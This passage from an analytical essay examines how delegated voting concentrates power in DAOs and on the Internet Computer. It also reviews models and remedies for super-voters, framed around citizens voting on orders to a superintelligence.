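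Token holders may be a poor guide to how often citizens would vote. A person with twenty dollars in tokens has little reason to read a proposal about interest rates, but a citizen would have much more reason to read an order about the army. Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2023), in *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs*, found that participation in four DAOs varied between proposals, which they attributed to differences in voters' interest. Citizens would probably turn out for a dramatic order too, so the danger would be greater with a dull one, such as a change to the rules on who may amend the voting software.

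Online hubs that list delegates and let holders choose one in a few clicks seem to increase both delegation and overall voting. Hall and Miyazaki found significant increases in both using a difference-in-differences design. They measured how much delegation changed in DAOs that built a hub and subtracted the change over the same period in DAOs that didn't, which cancels out influences that affect both groups equally, such as a general rise in enthusiasm for crypto. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which would be wrong if DAOs tended to build hubs when their members were already becoming more active. It also doesn't show whether the extra delegations went to new delegates or to the same few.

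### Ranked lists of delegates

Messias and Ide (2025), in *Fairness in Token Delegation*, argue that the order in which hubs usually list delegates contributes to concentration. On Tally, a popular hub, users can sort delegates by voting power, by number of delegators, or at random. With either of the first two orders, people see the leaders first and some choose them, which keeps the leaders at the top.

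The argument is plausible, but Messias and Ide did not test it. They relied on research showing that rankings influence shoppers on sites such as Amazon, and did not compare delegations before and after a change in the order of delegates. Hall also advises hubs not to sort delegates by the votes they already have. A later proposal goes further and would hide delegations from other voters while the delegations are being made.

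Messias and Ide measured how concentrated voting power is. They used the full record of delegations up to June 2025 for Uniswap, Compound, the lending service Aave, the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which provides readable names for blockchain addresses, and Nouns, which auctions digital artworks. They calculated the Gini coefficient and the Nakamoto coefficient, which is the smallest number of addresses that together control a given share of voting power. When that share is one half, the Nakamoto coefficient is the size of the decisive coalition if everyone entitled to vote does so and a simple majority wins.

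The Gini coefficient for delegated power was above 0.94 in all five DAOs. It took 13 delegates to reach half of the delegated power in Compound and 16 in Uniswap, but only one in ENS. Pahari and colleagues found that ENS allows voting with tokens from its own treasury, so that delegate may not be a person with a large following.

Messias and Ide say that delegation amplifies the inequality of ownership. In Compound, 19 addresses hold half of the tokens and 13 hold half of the delegated power, which fits their claim. In Uniswap, ownership is more concentrated than delegated power, since at most eight addresses control half of the tokens. But Uniswap's treasury alone holds 37 per cent of its tokens, so neither comparison isolates the effect of delegation.

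Counting delegators is more useful than counting tokens for a system of one person, one vote. The paper's appendix lists self-delegations separately, which makes this count possible. The last two columns below come from subtracting and dividing the appendix's other figures.

| DAO | Delegations | To oneself | Most received by one delegate | To someone else | Top delegate's share of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
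| Aave | 6,259 | 4,808 | 357 | 1,451 | 25% |
| Compound | 15,052 | 12,481 | 344 | 2,571 | 13% |
| ENS | 114,467 | 32,783 | 6,614 | 81,684 | 8% |
| Nouns | 964 | 615 | 18 | 349 | 5% |
| Uniswap | 49,635 | 45,664 | 454 | 3,971 | 11% |

In Uniswap, 92 per cent of delegations are from holders to themselves. This helps to explain why the paper reports a Gini coefficient of only 0.08 for the number of delegators per delegate. If nearly every "delegate" has exactly one delegator, themselves, the distribution is bound to look equal. Messias and Ide read the low coefficient as a sign of a broad base of support, but it is 0.71 among Uniswap delegates with more than one delegator.

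With self-delegations removed, a few delegates receive a large share of delegations even when every address counts equally. Aave's top delegate has a quarter of the delegations to others, slightly more than Haase's likely share of the Pirates who delegated, and its top three have about half. In Compound, the investment firms a16z and Polychain each have two addresses near the top of the list, and these four account for about 40 per cent. Some of the delegating addresses may belong to the firms themselves, and a single person can open dozens, so the figures are only a rough substitute for counting people. They do suggest that delegations can concentrate on a few delegates without unequal wealth being the cause.

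Messias and Ide also say in their abstract that delegations are "frequently misaligned" with what token holders want, but their evidence for this is much weaker. They collected posts from 14 DAO forums, including Arbitrum's, and matched 391 accounts to blockchain addresses. They used a language model to extract keywords from each person's posts, then grouped people by topic, such as treasury spending or the running of ENS. They report no figure for how often delegates and their delegators agree. The grouping is also unclear, since the sizes given for four of the five groups already add up to all 391 accounts.

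The Pirate Party data are better on this point because Kling and colleagues could compare actual votes. Even there, delegators agreed with their future delegates only modestly more than random pairs agreed with each other.

As a remedy, Messias and Ide propose that hubs recommend delegates whose interests match the user's. They base this on Wahl-O-Mat, a German website that compares users' answers to political questions with parties' positions. Matching could help little-known delegates attract votes. But two people who both post about the treasury may disagree about how to spend it, so a useful match would have to compare positions, as Wahl-O-Mat does. A hub that sent everyone with similar answers to the same delegate would also create new super-voters. If the votes commanded a superintelligence, whoever wrote the matching formula would have a great deal of power over who became a super-voter.

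### Buying and seizing votes

Anyone who buys a DAO's tokens also buys votes. Pahari and colleagues cite a study of 28 attacks on DAOs. In ten of them, the attackers bought many tokens on the open market and used the votes to take the treasury. Some DAOs defend themselves by making voters lock up their tokens for a period, so that an attacker would be left holding tokens the attack had made worthless. None of the DAOs in the sample that did this had suffered such an attack.

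As a side effect, the locks concentrated votes in the hands of intermediaries. Curve, a token exchange, gives the most votes and the largest share of its profits to holders who lock their tokens for four years. Many holders wanted the profits without the wait, so they gave their tokens to Convex, an intermediary that locks the tokens, passes on most of the profits and keeps the votes. Convex now has 53 per cent of the voting power in Curve, and similar firms have 57 per cent in Angle and 65 per cent in Balancer.

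The holders get a tradable receipt, but they can't exchange it with the intermediary for the original tokens, so they can't take back their votes. A single firm ended up with a majority without anyone having to deceive the holders, who gave up votes they rarely used in return for income and convenience. A popular vote on a superintelligence could ban permanent delegations, but it would also have to stop private deals that had the same effect.

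Exchanges also hold customers' tokens, and some have used them to vote. In October 2022 the exchange Binance registered a large block of Uniswap tokens. After a public outcry it withdrew the registration and called it a mistake.

The takeover of the Steem blockchain in 2020 went much further. Steem's token holders elect "witnesses" who run the network, and the twenty with the most votes can change its software. In February 2020 Justin Sun, the founder of a rival network called Tron, bought Steemit, a company that held a large block of Steem tokens. Users had expected the company not to vote with them. The sitting witnesses froze these tokens. On 2 March the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex voted with their customers' tokens, and candidates backed by Sun took all twenty places. Each holder could give the full weight of their tokens to up to thirty candidates, so a modest lead was enough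 to win every seat.

Binance and Huobi withdrew their votes after protests, but the two camps could not agree on who should run the network. On 20 March many users moved to Hive, a copy of the blockchain that left out Steemit's block of tokens. They could do this because Steem's code and records were public. Citizens who lost control of a superintelligence might not have another to move to.

On Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, people can buy votes without owning tokens. Holders can delegate to a service called LobbyFi, which sells the use of their votes and pays them part of the proceeds. In April 2025 one buyer paid 5 ether, about 10,000 dollars at the time, to direct some 19 million votes in the election of an oversight committee. The tokens behind those votes were worth several million dollars. The sale led Arbitrum's delegates to argue about whether to restrict the practice.

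Votes can be that cheap because a small holder's vote almost never decides anything, so the holder loses little by selling it. The same would be true of a citizen with one vote among millions. A market in delegations would therefore restore the influence of wealth in a system that had given everyone an equal vote, and control of a superintelligence would attract much richer buyers than a committee seat did.

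### Buterin's objection

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, made a more basic objection to delegation in February 2026. He argued that it leaves decisions to a small group of delegates and that their supporters have no influence once they have delegated.

Taken literally, this is too strong, because delegators can leave. Hall and Miyazaki also found that more active voters receive more delegations, which suggests that delegators know something about the people they choose. Delegates who want more delegations therefore have a reason to vote. But receiving delegations may also make people more active. Messias and Ide cite research in which people who received delegations became more engaged and more inclined to follow the majority, much as the Pirates' super-voters became more willing to vote yes.

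Choosing an active delegate is also different from influencing one afterwards, and few people seem to use their power to leave. Up to June 2025, ENS had logged 119,781 occasions on which an address set or changed its delegate, for 114,467 delegations, so most addresses must have chosen once and never changed. They may have been satisfied or may have forgotten, but either way a delegate planning to use their votes against them would have little reason to fear losing them.

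## Default and expiring delegation on the Internet Computer

Most ENS delegators seem to have chosen a delegate once and kept it. On the Internet Computer, the software picked a delegate for many token holders by default. The Internet Computer is a blockchain network that hosts other people's programs on machines around the world. DFINITY, a Swiss foundation, founded and still develops it. Token holders vote on changes to the network, and its software carries out the changes they adopt. That makes it the closest working analogue to a machine that acts on delegated votes, although voting power depends on tokens, as it does in ENS.

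### Neurons and following

Holders who want to vote must first lock some ICP, the network's token, in a "neuron". In early 2023, an eight-year lock doubled a neuron's votes and four years of age raised that total by a quarter, so 1,000 tokens could carry up to 2,500 votes (Schmid and Shestakov, 2024, *Blockchain Governance and Liquid Democracy*). In 2026 DFINITY proposed shorter locks and a different bonus curve.

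A neuron's owner can vote directly or delegate by "following" other neurons. *Democracy for DAOs* (Okutan, Schmid and Pignolet, 2025) explains that owners choose which neurons to follow on each topic and can follow several at once. The neuron then votes as the majority of them do, and abstains if there is no majority. If A follows B, C and D, and B and C vote yes, A votes yes. If A follows only B and C and they disagree, A abstains. An owner can therefore delegate to two neurons so that the vote is cast only if both agree.

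Following can also form chains. In *DFINITY Foundation Voting Power* (2022), a thread on the network's forum, a participant noted that two well-known neurons, ICPMN and cycledao, had begun to vote at exactly the same moment, which suggested that cycledao was following ICPMN. Each contained only about 10 tokens. Yet whenever ICPMN voted on a governance proposal, about 8.3 per cent of the network's voting power was cast the same way, or roughly 34 million votes by DFINITY's figures for the total. This made ICPMN a super-voter, though it had only about 20 votes of its own.

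According to the Internet Computer Wiki's *NNS Canisters*, the governance program automatically executes proposals that pass. It can, for example, change what the operators of the machines earn or install a new version of the network's protocol. A proposal passes as soon as more than half of all voting power supports it, even if days remain in the voting period. A delegate whose vote triggers more than half of all voting power can therefore pass a proposal before most voters have heard of it.

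### Following DFINITY by default

According to a participant in the forum thread *Increasing Decentralization on the Internet Computer*, every neuron created at the network's launch or in just over a year afterwards followed DFINITY on all topics unless its owner changed the setting. The participant said this gave DFINITY 98 per cent of all voting power on every topic except governance, where the default had ended by then.

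The 98 per cent that moved when DFINITY voted seems to include DFINITY's own neurons, which the participant put at just under 22 per cent, so about 76 per cent would have come from followers. A default can make indifference look like near-unanimous support, and nobody knows how many of these followers had thought about following DFINITY and were content to do so.

Voters decided to end the default for governance proposals by passing proposal 34485. DFINITY did not vote on it, and the other voters approved it overwhelmingly. The proposal was only a motion, so passing it did not change the software. About two months later, DFINITY submitted proposal 44947, which changed the code. Nearly everyone still followed DFINITY on the technical topic that covered this proposal, so DFINITY's vote was enough to pass it.

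DFINITY thus used its default votes to give some of them up. A less willing delegate could have used the same votes to keep the default, and the remaining 2 per cent could not have stopped it. If the designers of a popular vote on a superintelligence assigned a delegate to every citizen who had not picked one, citizens might need that delegate's consent to change that rule.

Proposal 34485 also made voting rewards depend on the topic. The network pays neurons for voting, whether they vote directly or by following, so owners now had a financial reason to set up following for governance. Because DFINITY was still abstaining on that topic, owners who wanted to earn the reward by following had to choose someone else. The participant in the decentralization thread thinks most would have chosen DFINITY again if it had been voting.

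According to a post in *Periodic confirmation of following is released!*, participation in governance votes was around 40 per cent shortly after the reset and later rose to about 60 per cent. On the technical topics, almost everyone was counted as taking part whenever DFINITY voted. Much of the difference must have come from neurons whose owners had never made a choice.

The foundation's own share of the votes fell from about 38 per cent around launch to 22 per cent in March 2022. DFINITY attributes the earlier figure to how few tokens other people had staked, and says it deliberately held back some of its own tokens. Ending the default did not cause that fall, but it did reduce the number of followers DFINITY had on governance proposals. When DFINITY began to vote on these proposals, its vote triggered about 27 per cent of the total, made up of its own 22 per cent and 5 per cent from people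 who had chosen to follow it.

By early 2025, however, another participant estimated DFINITY's share of the vote on motions at 34 per cent, made up of 20 per cent that it owned and 14 per cent from voluntary followers. The followers' share would be up from about 5 per cent. Participants have to infer these figures from jumps in the vote count, but an increase is plausible. DFINITY builds the software, and owners who have to name somebody may well choose the organisation that knows it best.

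The reset also left the default in place for technical topics, where votes had the most direct effect. Many technical proposals change the running software, whereas someone must implement a motion after it passes. DFINITY still controlled a majority on its own on these technical topics.

### Confirming or losing a delegation

Some of the neurons that followed DFINITY belonged to people who had lost their keys, lost interest or died. In 2022 voters approved a proposal to make owners periodically confirm whom they follow. DFINITY objected to that version because it could have made urgent decisions too slow, and presented its own design in August 2024. Voters approved the final version in another motion, and it took effect in January 2025.

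The Internet Computer requires the owner of each neuron to vote directly, set whom the neuron follows, or confirm its existing settings at least once every six months. According to *NNS / SNS Update* (2025), a forum post on the software release that activated this rule, a neuron's votes begin to lose influence after six months without any of these actions. After seven months they have none, and the neuron stops following others on every topic except neuron management.

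DFINITY first suggested that a neuron's voting power decline from the fifth month without action to the sixth. In *Periodic confirmation*, the thread on the design, it moved the decline a month later so that one action every half year would be enough. If the decline is linear, as in the original plan, a neuron with 1,000 votes would have about 500 midway through the seventh month.

A neuron regains its votes as soon as its owner takes any of the three actions, according to a post in *Redesign Periodic Followee Confirmation*, although after seven months the owner also has to choose delegates again. But the software records how many votes each neuron has when someone submits a proposal, so an owner who returns in the middle of a vote has no influence on that proposal. DFINITY saw some merit in this, since a neuron that had been silent for months could not suddenly swing a result.

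The same feature would make it harder for inactive voters to return and block a harmful proposal. Under this rule, the last-minute voters who saved Indexed Finance's treasury would have had no votes if they had been inactive for seven months. A superintelligence vote with such a rule would need an exception for returning citizens or some other way to stop a proposal.

Confirmation is also a weak test of attention. DFINITY's web application shows a warning a month before a neuron starts to lose votes and lets the owner confirm all neurons with a single button. One forum participant complained that someone could collect rewards by confirming and doing nothing else. A direct vote also resets the clock for the whole neuron, so an owner who votes on one motion every five months can keep following DFINITY on technical topics without ever having chosen to.

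DFINITY took away votes, and not only delegations, so that proposals could pass quickly. Suppose a network has 100 votes, of which 55 are active and 45 dormant. If the dormant votes count towards the total, a proposal needs 51 of the 55 active votes to pass at once, compared with 28 if they don't. DFINITY feared that the higher requirement would make it impossible to fix a security flaw in time.

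### The fall from 94.8 to 87.8 per cent

A few weeks after the release, a participant in its thread compared the votes DFINITY had triggered on three topics before and after it. In *Redesign Periodic Followee Confirmation*, a participant later gave figures for motions and for DFINITY's own neurons. These are participants' calculations, not official statistics.

| Share of voting power | Before | After |
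|---|---|---|
| Set off by DFINITY on application canister management | 94.8% | 87.8% |
| Set off by DFINITY on node administration | 86% | 81.7% |
| Set off by DFINITY on deployment of node software | 94.5% | 97.1% |
| Set off by DFINITY on motions | 34.1% | 42% |
| Owned by DFINITY | 20.03% | 25.53% |

The fall from 94.8 to 87.8 per cent concerns only one topic, the management of application canisters (programs that run on the network). The figures measure the share of voting power that was cast when DFINITY voted, including DFINITY's own votes. They do not measure how many people across the whole network delegate, or how much of the vote they cast by delegation.

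The participant attributed the fall mainly to owners of 30 million votes who had stopped following DFINITY and voted individually, rather than to the expiry of votes. If they had kept following it, the figure would have been 94.6 per cent, almost the same as at the start.

The other numbers in the threads are consistent with this. The network had about 497 million votes before the rule took effect, and DFINITY's 94.8 per cent was about 471 million. By the time of the comparison, 66 million votes had expired, and DFINITY's 87.8 per cent of the remaining 431 million was about 379 million. DFINITY's block therefore lost about 93 million votes, 30 million through departures and most of the rest through expiry. But the expired votes also left the total, so their loss hardly changed DFINITY's percentage.

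The reminders may have prompted the owners of those 30 million votes to reconsider, as expiry is meant to do, but the participant did not establish when or why they left. Another participant objected that the deployment topic, where DFINITY's share rose, matters little because it only rolls out software that voters have already approved. The objector expected substantial falls on five more important topics and asked for the figures, but the first participant declined to calculate them.

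### Do active voters gain power?

Before the release, critics predicted that expiry would strengthen whoever stayed active. In *Periodic confirmation*, one critic assumed that only 40 per cent of voting power would remain active, which would have raised DFINITY's share from 19.73 to 49.3 per cent. A defender of the design assumed that 80 per cent would. According to the later thread, 107.7 million votes had lapsed by late March 2025 and 389.5 million, or 78 per cent, remained active. This was closer to the defender's figure, though more votes were still due to lapse.

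The critics were nevertheless right about the arithmetic. When the total falls from 497 million to 389.5 million, each remaining vote counts for 27.6 per cent more. DFINITY's share rose by about that proportion without it acquiring any tokens.

Defenders replied that a delegate with many dormant followers would lose more than it gained. Whether that happens depends on whom the dormant voters were following. Imagine a leader who casts 40 of 100 votes, 20 of them delegated, and suppose that 20 votes lapse:

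- If none of the lapsed votes followed the leader, the leader has 40 of 80, or 50 per cent.
- If 8 of them did, the leader has 32 of 80, still 40 per cent.
- If all 20 did, the leader has 20 of 80, or 25 per cent.

If a leader has a share *s* of the votes, a share *L* of all votes lapses, and a fraction *f* of the lapsed votes followed the leader, the leader's new share is (*s* − *fL*) / (1 − *L*). This is lower than *s* only if *f* is greater than *s*. Expiry therefore reduces the share of a leader who is more popular among dormant voters than among voters as a whole, and increases it if the leader is less popular among them.

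DFINITY's share of the vote on motions rose from 34.1 per cent of 497 million votes to 42 per cent of 389.5 million. Its total fell from about 170 million to 164 million, a loss of only about 6 million of the 108 million votes that lapsed. The earlier reset had already removed most dormant followers on that topic, so expiry mostly removed votes that nobody was casting. The defenders' reply therefore fails for the one topic on which delegation had become reasonably voluntary.

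On the technical topics, DFINITY's share was so high that expiry could barely reduce it. Even if all 107.7 million lapsed votes had been following DFINITY, a share of 94.8 per cent would have fallen only to about 93.4 per cent. It could fall much further only if active people chose someone else.

The number of votes needed for an immediate majority also fell, from about 249 million to 195 million. Defenders answered that an outside attacker would still have to buy an enormous number of tokens, because those in dormant neurons remained locked. That is reasonable for outsiders but less reassuring about delegates who already have followers, since they don't need to buy anything.

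Several participants preferred to delete the delegations of inactive owners but keep their votes in the total, and one suggested reserving fast majorities for certain kinds of proposal. Combining these rules looks safer for a popular vote on a superintelligence. A quick procedure could cover narrow repairs, while other orders would need support from a majority of all citizens. DFINITY's worry about the votes of the dead would matter less there, because a state can remove dead citizens from the electoral roll, whereas a blockchain has no record of which inactive owners have died.

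### How concentrated is the voting power?

Voters on the Internet Computer have no official record of how many votes each delegate carries. In *Graph of follower relationships for known neurons*, Chad asked for these figures for a university paper. A member of the network's governance team replied that the system had no metric for them and suggested looking for sudden jumps in a proposal's vote count. By contrast, Pirate Party members could see who had delegated to Martin Haase.

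Schmid and Shestakov faced the same obstacle when they measured concentration in early 2023. They used the Gini coefficient and the Nakamoto coefficient (for 51 per cent of the votes) to compare the Internet Computer with Gitcoin.

| Network | Gini coefficient | Nakamoto coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Gitcoin | 0.992 | 25 |
| Internet Computer | 0.844 | 247 |

They conclude that the Internet Computer is less centralised, but the comparison is uneven because the Gitcoin figures include delegated tokens, while those for the Internet Computer leave out following. They could also retrieve only 18,259 of the network's 151,937 neurons, about 12 per cent, through the public interface.

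Moreover, the figure of 247 counts neurons, and one owner can have many. DFINITY's own list from March 2022 contains 77 voting neurons. If the participants' figures for the technical topics are even roughly right, a count that included following would have given a Nakamoto coefficient of one on those topics, because DFINITY could reach a majority alone.

The Gitcoin results are more reliable. The top ten delegates held 47.9 per cent of all delegates' voting power, and the top fifty held 93.8 per cent. Some of them held few tokens themselves, so much of their voting power came from delegation. They also voted more than others did. The ten largest voters cast 73.4 per cent of the votes in Gitcoin's off-chain ballots and 78.5 per cent in its on-chain ballots.

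### Smaller organisations on the same framework

The Internet Computer also offers its voting system to applications, such as a chat service or a game, so that each application's token holders can govern it as a separate DAO. Okutan and colleagues, one of whom works at DFINITY, studied 14 of these DAOs and more than 3,000 proposals up to September 2024. On average, 64 per cent of the voting power took part in a decision, compared with between 29 and 39 per cent in earlier research on Compound, Uniswap, ENS and Gitcoin. Participation increased over time in most of the 14. At OpenChat, the chat service, it rose from 52 per cent in January 2024 to 71 per cent in September.

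The paper credits free voting, rewards and easy delegation for the high participation rate. Higher turnout could weaken super-voters if low turnout makes them powerful in other DAOs, but it increases their share if the extra votes come through the same few delegates. The paper doesn't show which happens here, because the participation rate counts voting power without separating votes that owners cast themselves from votes their neurons cast by following.

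One result suggests that much of the participation comes from following. Participation was typically lower on "critical" proposals, such as transfers from the treasury, and Okutan and colleagues think this is mainly because owners have to make more effort to set up following for them. That extra effort would not affect people who read and voted on each proposal themselves.

The speed of decisions also suggests that voting power is concentrated. The average proposal passed in 1.14 days, although the default voting period for ordinary proposals is four to eight days. A proposal passes early only when more than half of the total voting power supports it. In ICPanda, a DAO built around a joke currency, proposals passed in less than four hours on average. Either many holders read proposals and voted within hours of publication, or a few large neurons and their followers had enough voting power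 to pass them.

Approval averaged 96.8 per cent across the 14 DAOs, and none ever rejected an upgrade to the shared framework. Okutan and colleagues acknowledge that high approval and fast decisions can indicate either trust or centralisation, and suggest that a few powerful neurons may dominate ICPanda. They leave delegation patterns and inequalities of power to future research. The data should be easier to obtain than on the main network, because these smaller DAOs publish whom each neuron follows.

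## Why delegations pile up, and two tested ways to spread them

In the Pirate Party and in most of the blockchain organisations, a few delegates gathered a large share of the delegated votes, even though these groups had very different members, rules and stakes. Several causes were at work at once, so it is hard to separate them using the records alone, but researchers can vary one at a time in a model. The cause most often suspected is preferential attachment, in which delegates attract more delegations because they are already popular.

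Two studies model this process, and each tests a different remedy. In one, people name several delegates and a program chooses among them, and in the other, delegations are hidden from everyone until the count. Both remedies greatly reduced concentration, but they were tested only on simulated delegators.

### A model in which people arrive one at a time

*The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (Gölz, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) models an electorate that people join one at a time. The first person votes directly. Each later arrival delegates with probability *d* and otherwise votes directly. A delegator names *k* people who arrived earlier.

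A third number, *γ* (gamma), sets how strongly popularity attracts delegations. The chance of naming someone is proportional to (1 + *k*) raised to the power *γ*, where *k* is the number of times others have already named them. At *γ* = 0, a newcomer is equally likely to name anyone. At *γ* = 1, someone named by nine others is ten times as likely to be chosen as someone named by nobody, and at *γ* = 2 a hundred times as likely.

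In the model, newcomers delegate only to people who joined before them, so delegations can't form loops. Gölz and colleagues think it plausible that most real delegations also go to people with more experience of the platform. They couldn't check this because the Pirate Party's data privacy officer could not share the party's data with them.

### Super-voters without any favouritism

Even if everyone names one delegate at random (*k* = 1, *γ* = 0), votes become unevenly spread because delegation is transitive. Suppose that 100 people have arrived and that 30 of their votes end up with A. A newcomer who delegates picks one of the 100 at random, so A has a 30 per cent chance of gaining the vote, while a voter with no delegators has a 1 per cent chance. A's chance is higher only because votes delegated to A's followers also pass to A.

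If A has *S* of the votes of *t* people, the next arrival adds a vote to A with probability *d* × *S*/*t*, so A's weight grows on average by a factor of 1 + *d*/*t* with each arrival. If A was the first person and half of the later arrivals delegate (*d* = 0.5), A's average weight rises from 1 to 1.5 after the second arrival, 1.875 after the third and about 2.19 after the fourth. Gölz and colleagues prove that after many arrivals, A's average weight is close to *t* to the power *d*, divided by a constant slightly below 1. On average, the heaviest delegate has at least as much weight as the first person.

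The table gives that average for two values of *d*. Its last column covers people who name two delegates, a case discussed later, and shows only the part of the heaviest weight that grows with the population.

| People | One name, half delegate | One name, four fifths delegate | Two names: log₂ log *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 43 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 113 | 1,702 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,128 | 67,744 | 3.8 |

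As the electorate grows, delegates' weights grow quickly, but their shares of the total vote shrink. If four fifths of people delegate, the first person casts 43 per cent of the votes among 100 people and less than 7 per cent among a million. Choosing delegates at random can therefore produce super-voters in a large electorate, but it gives one person a majority only if almost everyone delegates.

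That could easily happen with orders to an obedient superintelligence. If each of ten million citizens votes directly on only two of a hundred daily orders, *d* is 0.98 for any one order, and by the same formula the first voter holds about 73 per cent of all votes on average. The model is too crude to be a forecast, since real citizens wouldn't choose delegates at random and the first person in the model always votes. But if nearly everyone delegates and delegates pass votes on, one person can end up with a majority of the votes even if nobody favours popular delegates.

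A few runs with an enormous super-voter could pull up the average, so Gölz and colleagues also prove that the heaviest weight grows at least as a power of *t* in almost every run once *t* is large. They follow the combined weight of the first log *t* people as the population repeatedly doubles. With each doubling, that weight almost certainly grows by a factor of at least 1 + *d*/4, so after enough doublings it is a power of *t*. Because the group is so small, at least one member must have a large part of that weight. The exponent they can guarantee this way is lower than the one for the average. If half of the people delegate, it is just under 0.17 instead of 0.5.

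### Naming two delegates

The remedy is to let each delegator name two people they trust. A program traces each name through any further delegations to the person who would cast the vote, then gives the vote to whichever of the two has less weight at that point. Gölz and colleagues call this the greedy mechanism because it decides each delegation as it arrives and never revises the decision.

In a small example, eight people arrive in alphabetical order. A and B vote directly, and the others each name two people. The table shows the weights of A and B when only the first name counts and when the program picks the lighter option, with ties going to the first name.

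| Arrival | Names | Weights of A and B, first name only | Program picks | Weights of A and B, two names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (votes) | 1 and 0 | – | 1 and 0 |
| B | (votes) | 1 and 1 | – | 1 and 1 |
| C | A, B | 2 and 1 | A | 2 and 1 |
| D | C, B | 3 and 1 | B | 2 and 2 |
| E | A, D | 4 and 1 | A | 3 and 2 |
| F | D, C | 5 and 1 | D | 3 and 3 |
| G | B, E | 5 and 2 | B | 3 and 4 |
| H | E, G | 6 and 2 | E | 4 and 4 |

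If the first name decides, A ends up with six of the eight votes, even though only C and E put A first. By the time F arrives, four of the five people already there lead to A. With two names, D's vote goes to B because C leads to A, who has more votes. Later arrivals who name D are then led to B instead of A.

In a large electorate, the effect is much stronger than in this example. A heavy delegate gains a vote only if both names lead to someone at least as heavy. If a tenth of all votes lead to delegates above a certain weight, the chance that two random names both lead to such delegates is a hundredth. Roughly a hundredth of votes will then lead to delegates one step heavier, a ten-thousandth to the next step, and a hundred-millionth to the one after. The exact calculation includes multipliers that slow the first few steps, but the squaring soon outweighs them. After about log₂ log *t*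 squarings, the share is less than one vote in *t*, so no delegate is heavier than that step.

Gölz and colleagues prove that the heaviest weight is log₂ log *t* plus an amount that stays bounded as *t* grows. In the earlier table, going from 100 people to a million adds less than two votes. The bounded amount depends on the share of people who delegate, and it can be large. If 98 per cent delegate, each direct voter has 50 votes on average, so the heaviest must have at least 50.

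Computer scientists call this effect the power of two choices and use it to distribute work among machines. If *n* balls fall into *n* bins at random, the fullest bin has on the order of log *n* / log log *n* balls. If each ball instead goes into the emptier of two random bins, the fullest bin has on the order of log log *n*.

The gain comes entirely from picking the option with fewer votes. At *γ* = 0, if the program picked one of the two names at random, the votes would be spread exactly as if each delegator had named one person.

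### The best arrangement is hard to find

In a real election, the program would know which delegates everyone had named before it assigned any votes, so it could do better than settling each delegation in turn. Gölz and colleagues define the task as choosing one of the named delegates for each delegator. The program must first get as many votes as possible to someone who votes directly, then minimize the weight of the heaviest voter among the arrangements that achieve this. The order matters because a program that only minimized the heaviest weight could do so by discarding votes.

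The task is equivalent to a known network-flow problem, in which every junction must send all of its water down a single pipe and the aim is to minimize the amount reaching the fullest outlet. In both problems, each choice can affect the others. Redirecting one delegator also moves every vote that person has received, which may upset a balance the program had reached elsewhere.

This interaction makes the task NP-hard, meaning that no fast algorithm can solve every case unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. With *V* direct voters, it is also NP-hard to guarantee a heaviest weight within ½ log₂ *V* times the lowest possible, even if nobody names more than two people. The best fast algorithm that Gölz and colleagues know of guarantees a heaviest weight of at most 1 + ln *V* times the lowest possible.

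With 1,000 direct voters, the two factors are about 5 and 7.9. If the best arrangement gave the heaviest delegate 100 votes, the algorithm would give nobody more than about 790, and no fast method could guarantee a maximum of 500 in every case. The algorithm first solves an easier version of the problem, in which votes can be split into fractions, then rounds the answer so that each whole vote goes to one delegate.

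Typical networks are much easier to solve than the worst case. In simulations with *d* = 0.5 and *γ* = 1, an exact solver, the approximation algorithm and a greedy method adapted to general networks all produced similar maximum weights. The greedy method was by far the fastest. Gölz and colleagues conclude that a program could resolve delegations almost optimally even for a whole country.

Gölz and colleagues also tested letting votes split between the delegates a person names, much as Ford had recommended. The largest weight held by any delegate was almost the same as with whole votes. They prefer whole votes because each delegator then has a single representative to watch and, if necessary, leave.

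### When popularity attracts delegations

Gölz and colleagues' theorem about two names assumes that newcomers ignore popularity (*γ* = 0). To find out what happens otherwise, they simulated electorates of 5,000 people, 100 times for each setting. Giving two names reduced the heaviest weight nearly as much at *γ* = 1 as at *γ* = 0, for various values of *d*.

The researchers suspect that real delegation networks resemble *γ* = 1. They show that, when each delegator names only one person, a slightly altered version of this case has the same lower bound as *γ* = 0. In this version, a newcomer in effect picks someone at random and then, half of the time, names that person's delegate instead. The vote reaches the same final voter either way, so the weights grow as they would if popularity had no influence.

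The remedy fails if popularity has much more influence than that. At *γ* = 2, one voter received nearly every delegated vote whether people named one delegate or two. In those runs, 99 per cent of delegators named the same person twice, and 98.8 per cent gave both names to the heaviest voter. For some values of *γ* above 1, asking for two names increased concentration, because each delegator added two mentions to the network and the leader's advantage grew faster.

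Gölz and colleagues dismiss such high values of *γ* as unrealistic. They may be right, but almost total concentration does occur. DFINITY's vote triggered nearly 95 per cent of the voting power on one topic, mostly because of a default. When a default fills in the same name for everyone, the program cannot spread the delegations.

Letting delegators name more than two people helped only slightly more than letting them name two. Much of the benefit remained even if only some delegators named two, which is useful to designers because many would probably refuse. Someone may trust only one person enough, or may want a particular delegate and see no reason to let a program send their vote elsewhere. Requiring a second name wouldn't help much, since they could add someone very popular, knowing that the program would almost never choose a person with so many votes.

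Delegates could also get round the rule together. Suppose X has 1,000 delegators and nine allies who have none. X has 1,001 votes and is plainly a super-voter. If X asks each delegator to name two of the ten at random, the program can give each member of the group about 101 votes. No member then stands out, but the group still casts 1,010 votes as a block. For the capture of a superintelligence, the independence of the people in a decisive coalition matters at least as much as how many votes the largest member holds, and Gölz and colleagues' program does nothing to ensure that independence.

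The program would also have power, since it decides who represents whom. Gölz and colleagues suggest dividing the process into two stages to prevent suspicion. People would first name their delegates or register to vote, and the program would settle the delegations before anyone had voted, so it could not use the votes to favour a side. The vote would follow, and delegators who disliked the result could still override it by voting directly. People who already knew how the leading delegates would vote could still tamper with the program, so citizens would need to be able to rerun it themselves.

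### Sealing delegations until the count

A system could hide delegates' popularity instead of correcting for it afterwards. Messias and Ide suspected that delegation hubs help the leading delegates by listing them first. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (Li and Pournaras, July 2026, revised November 2026) proposes hiding every delegation until the count.

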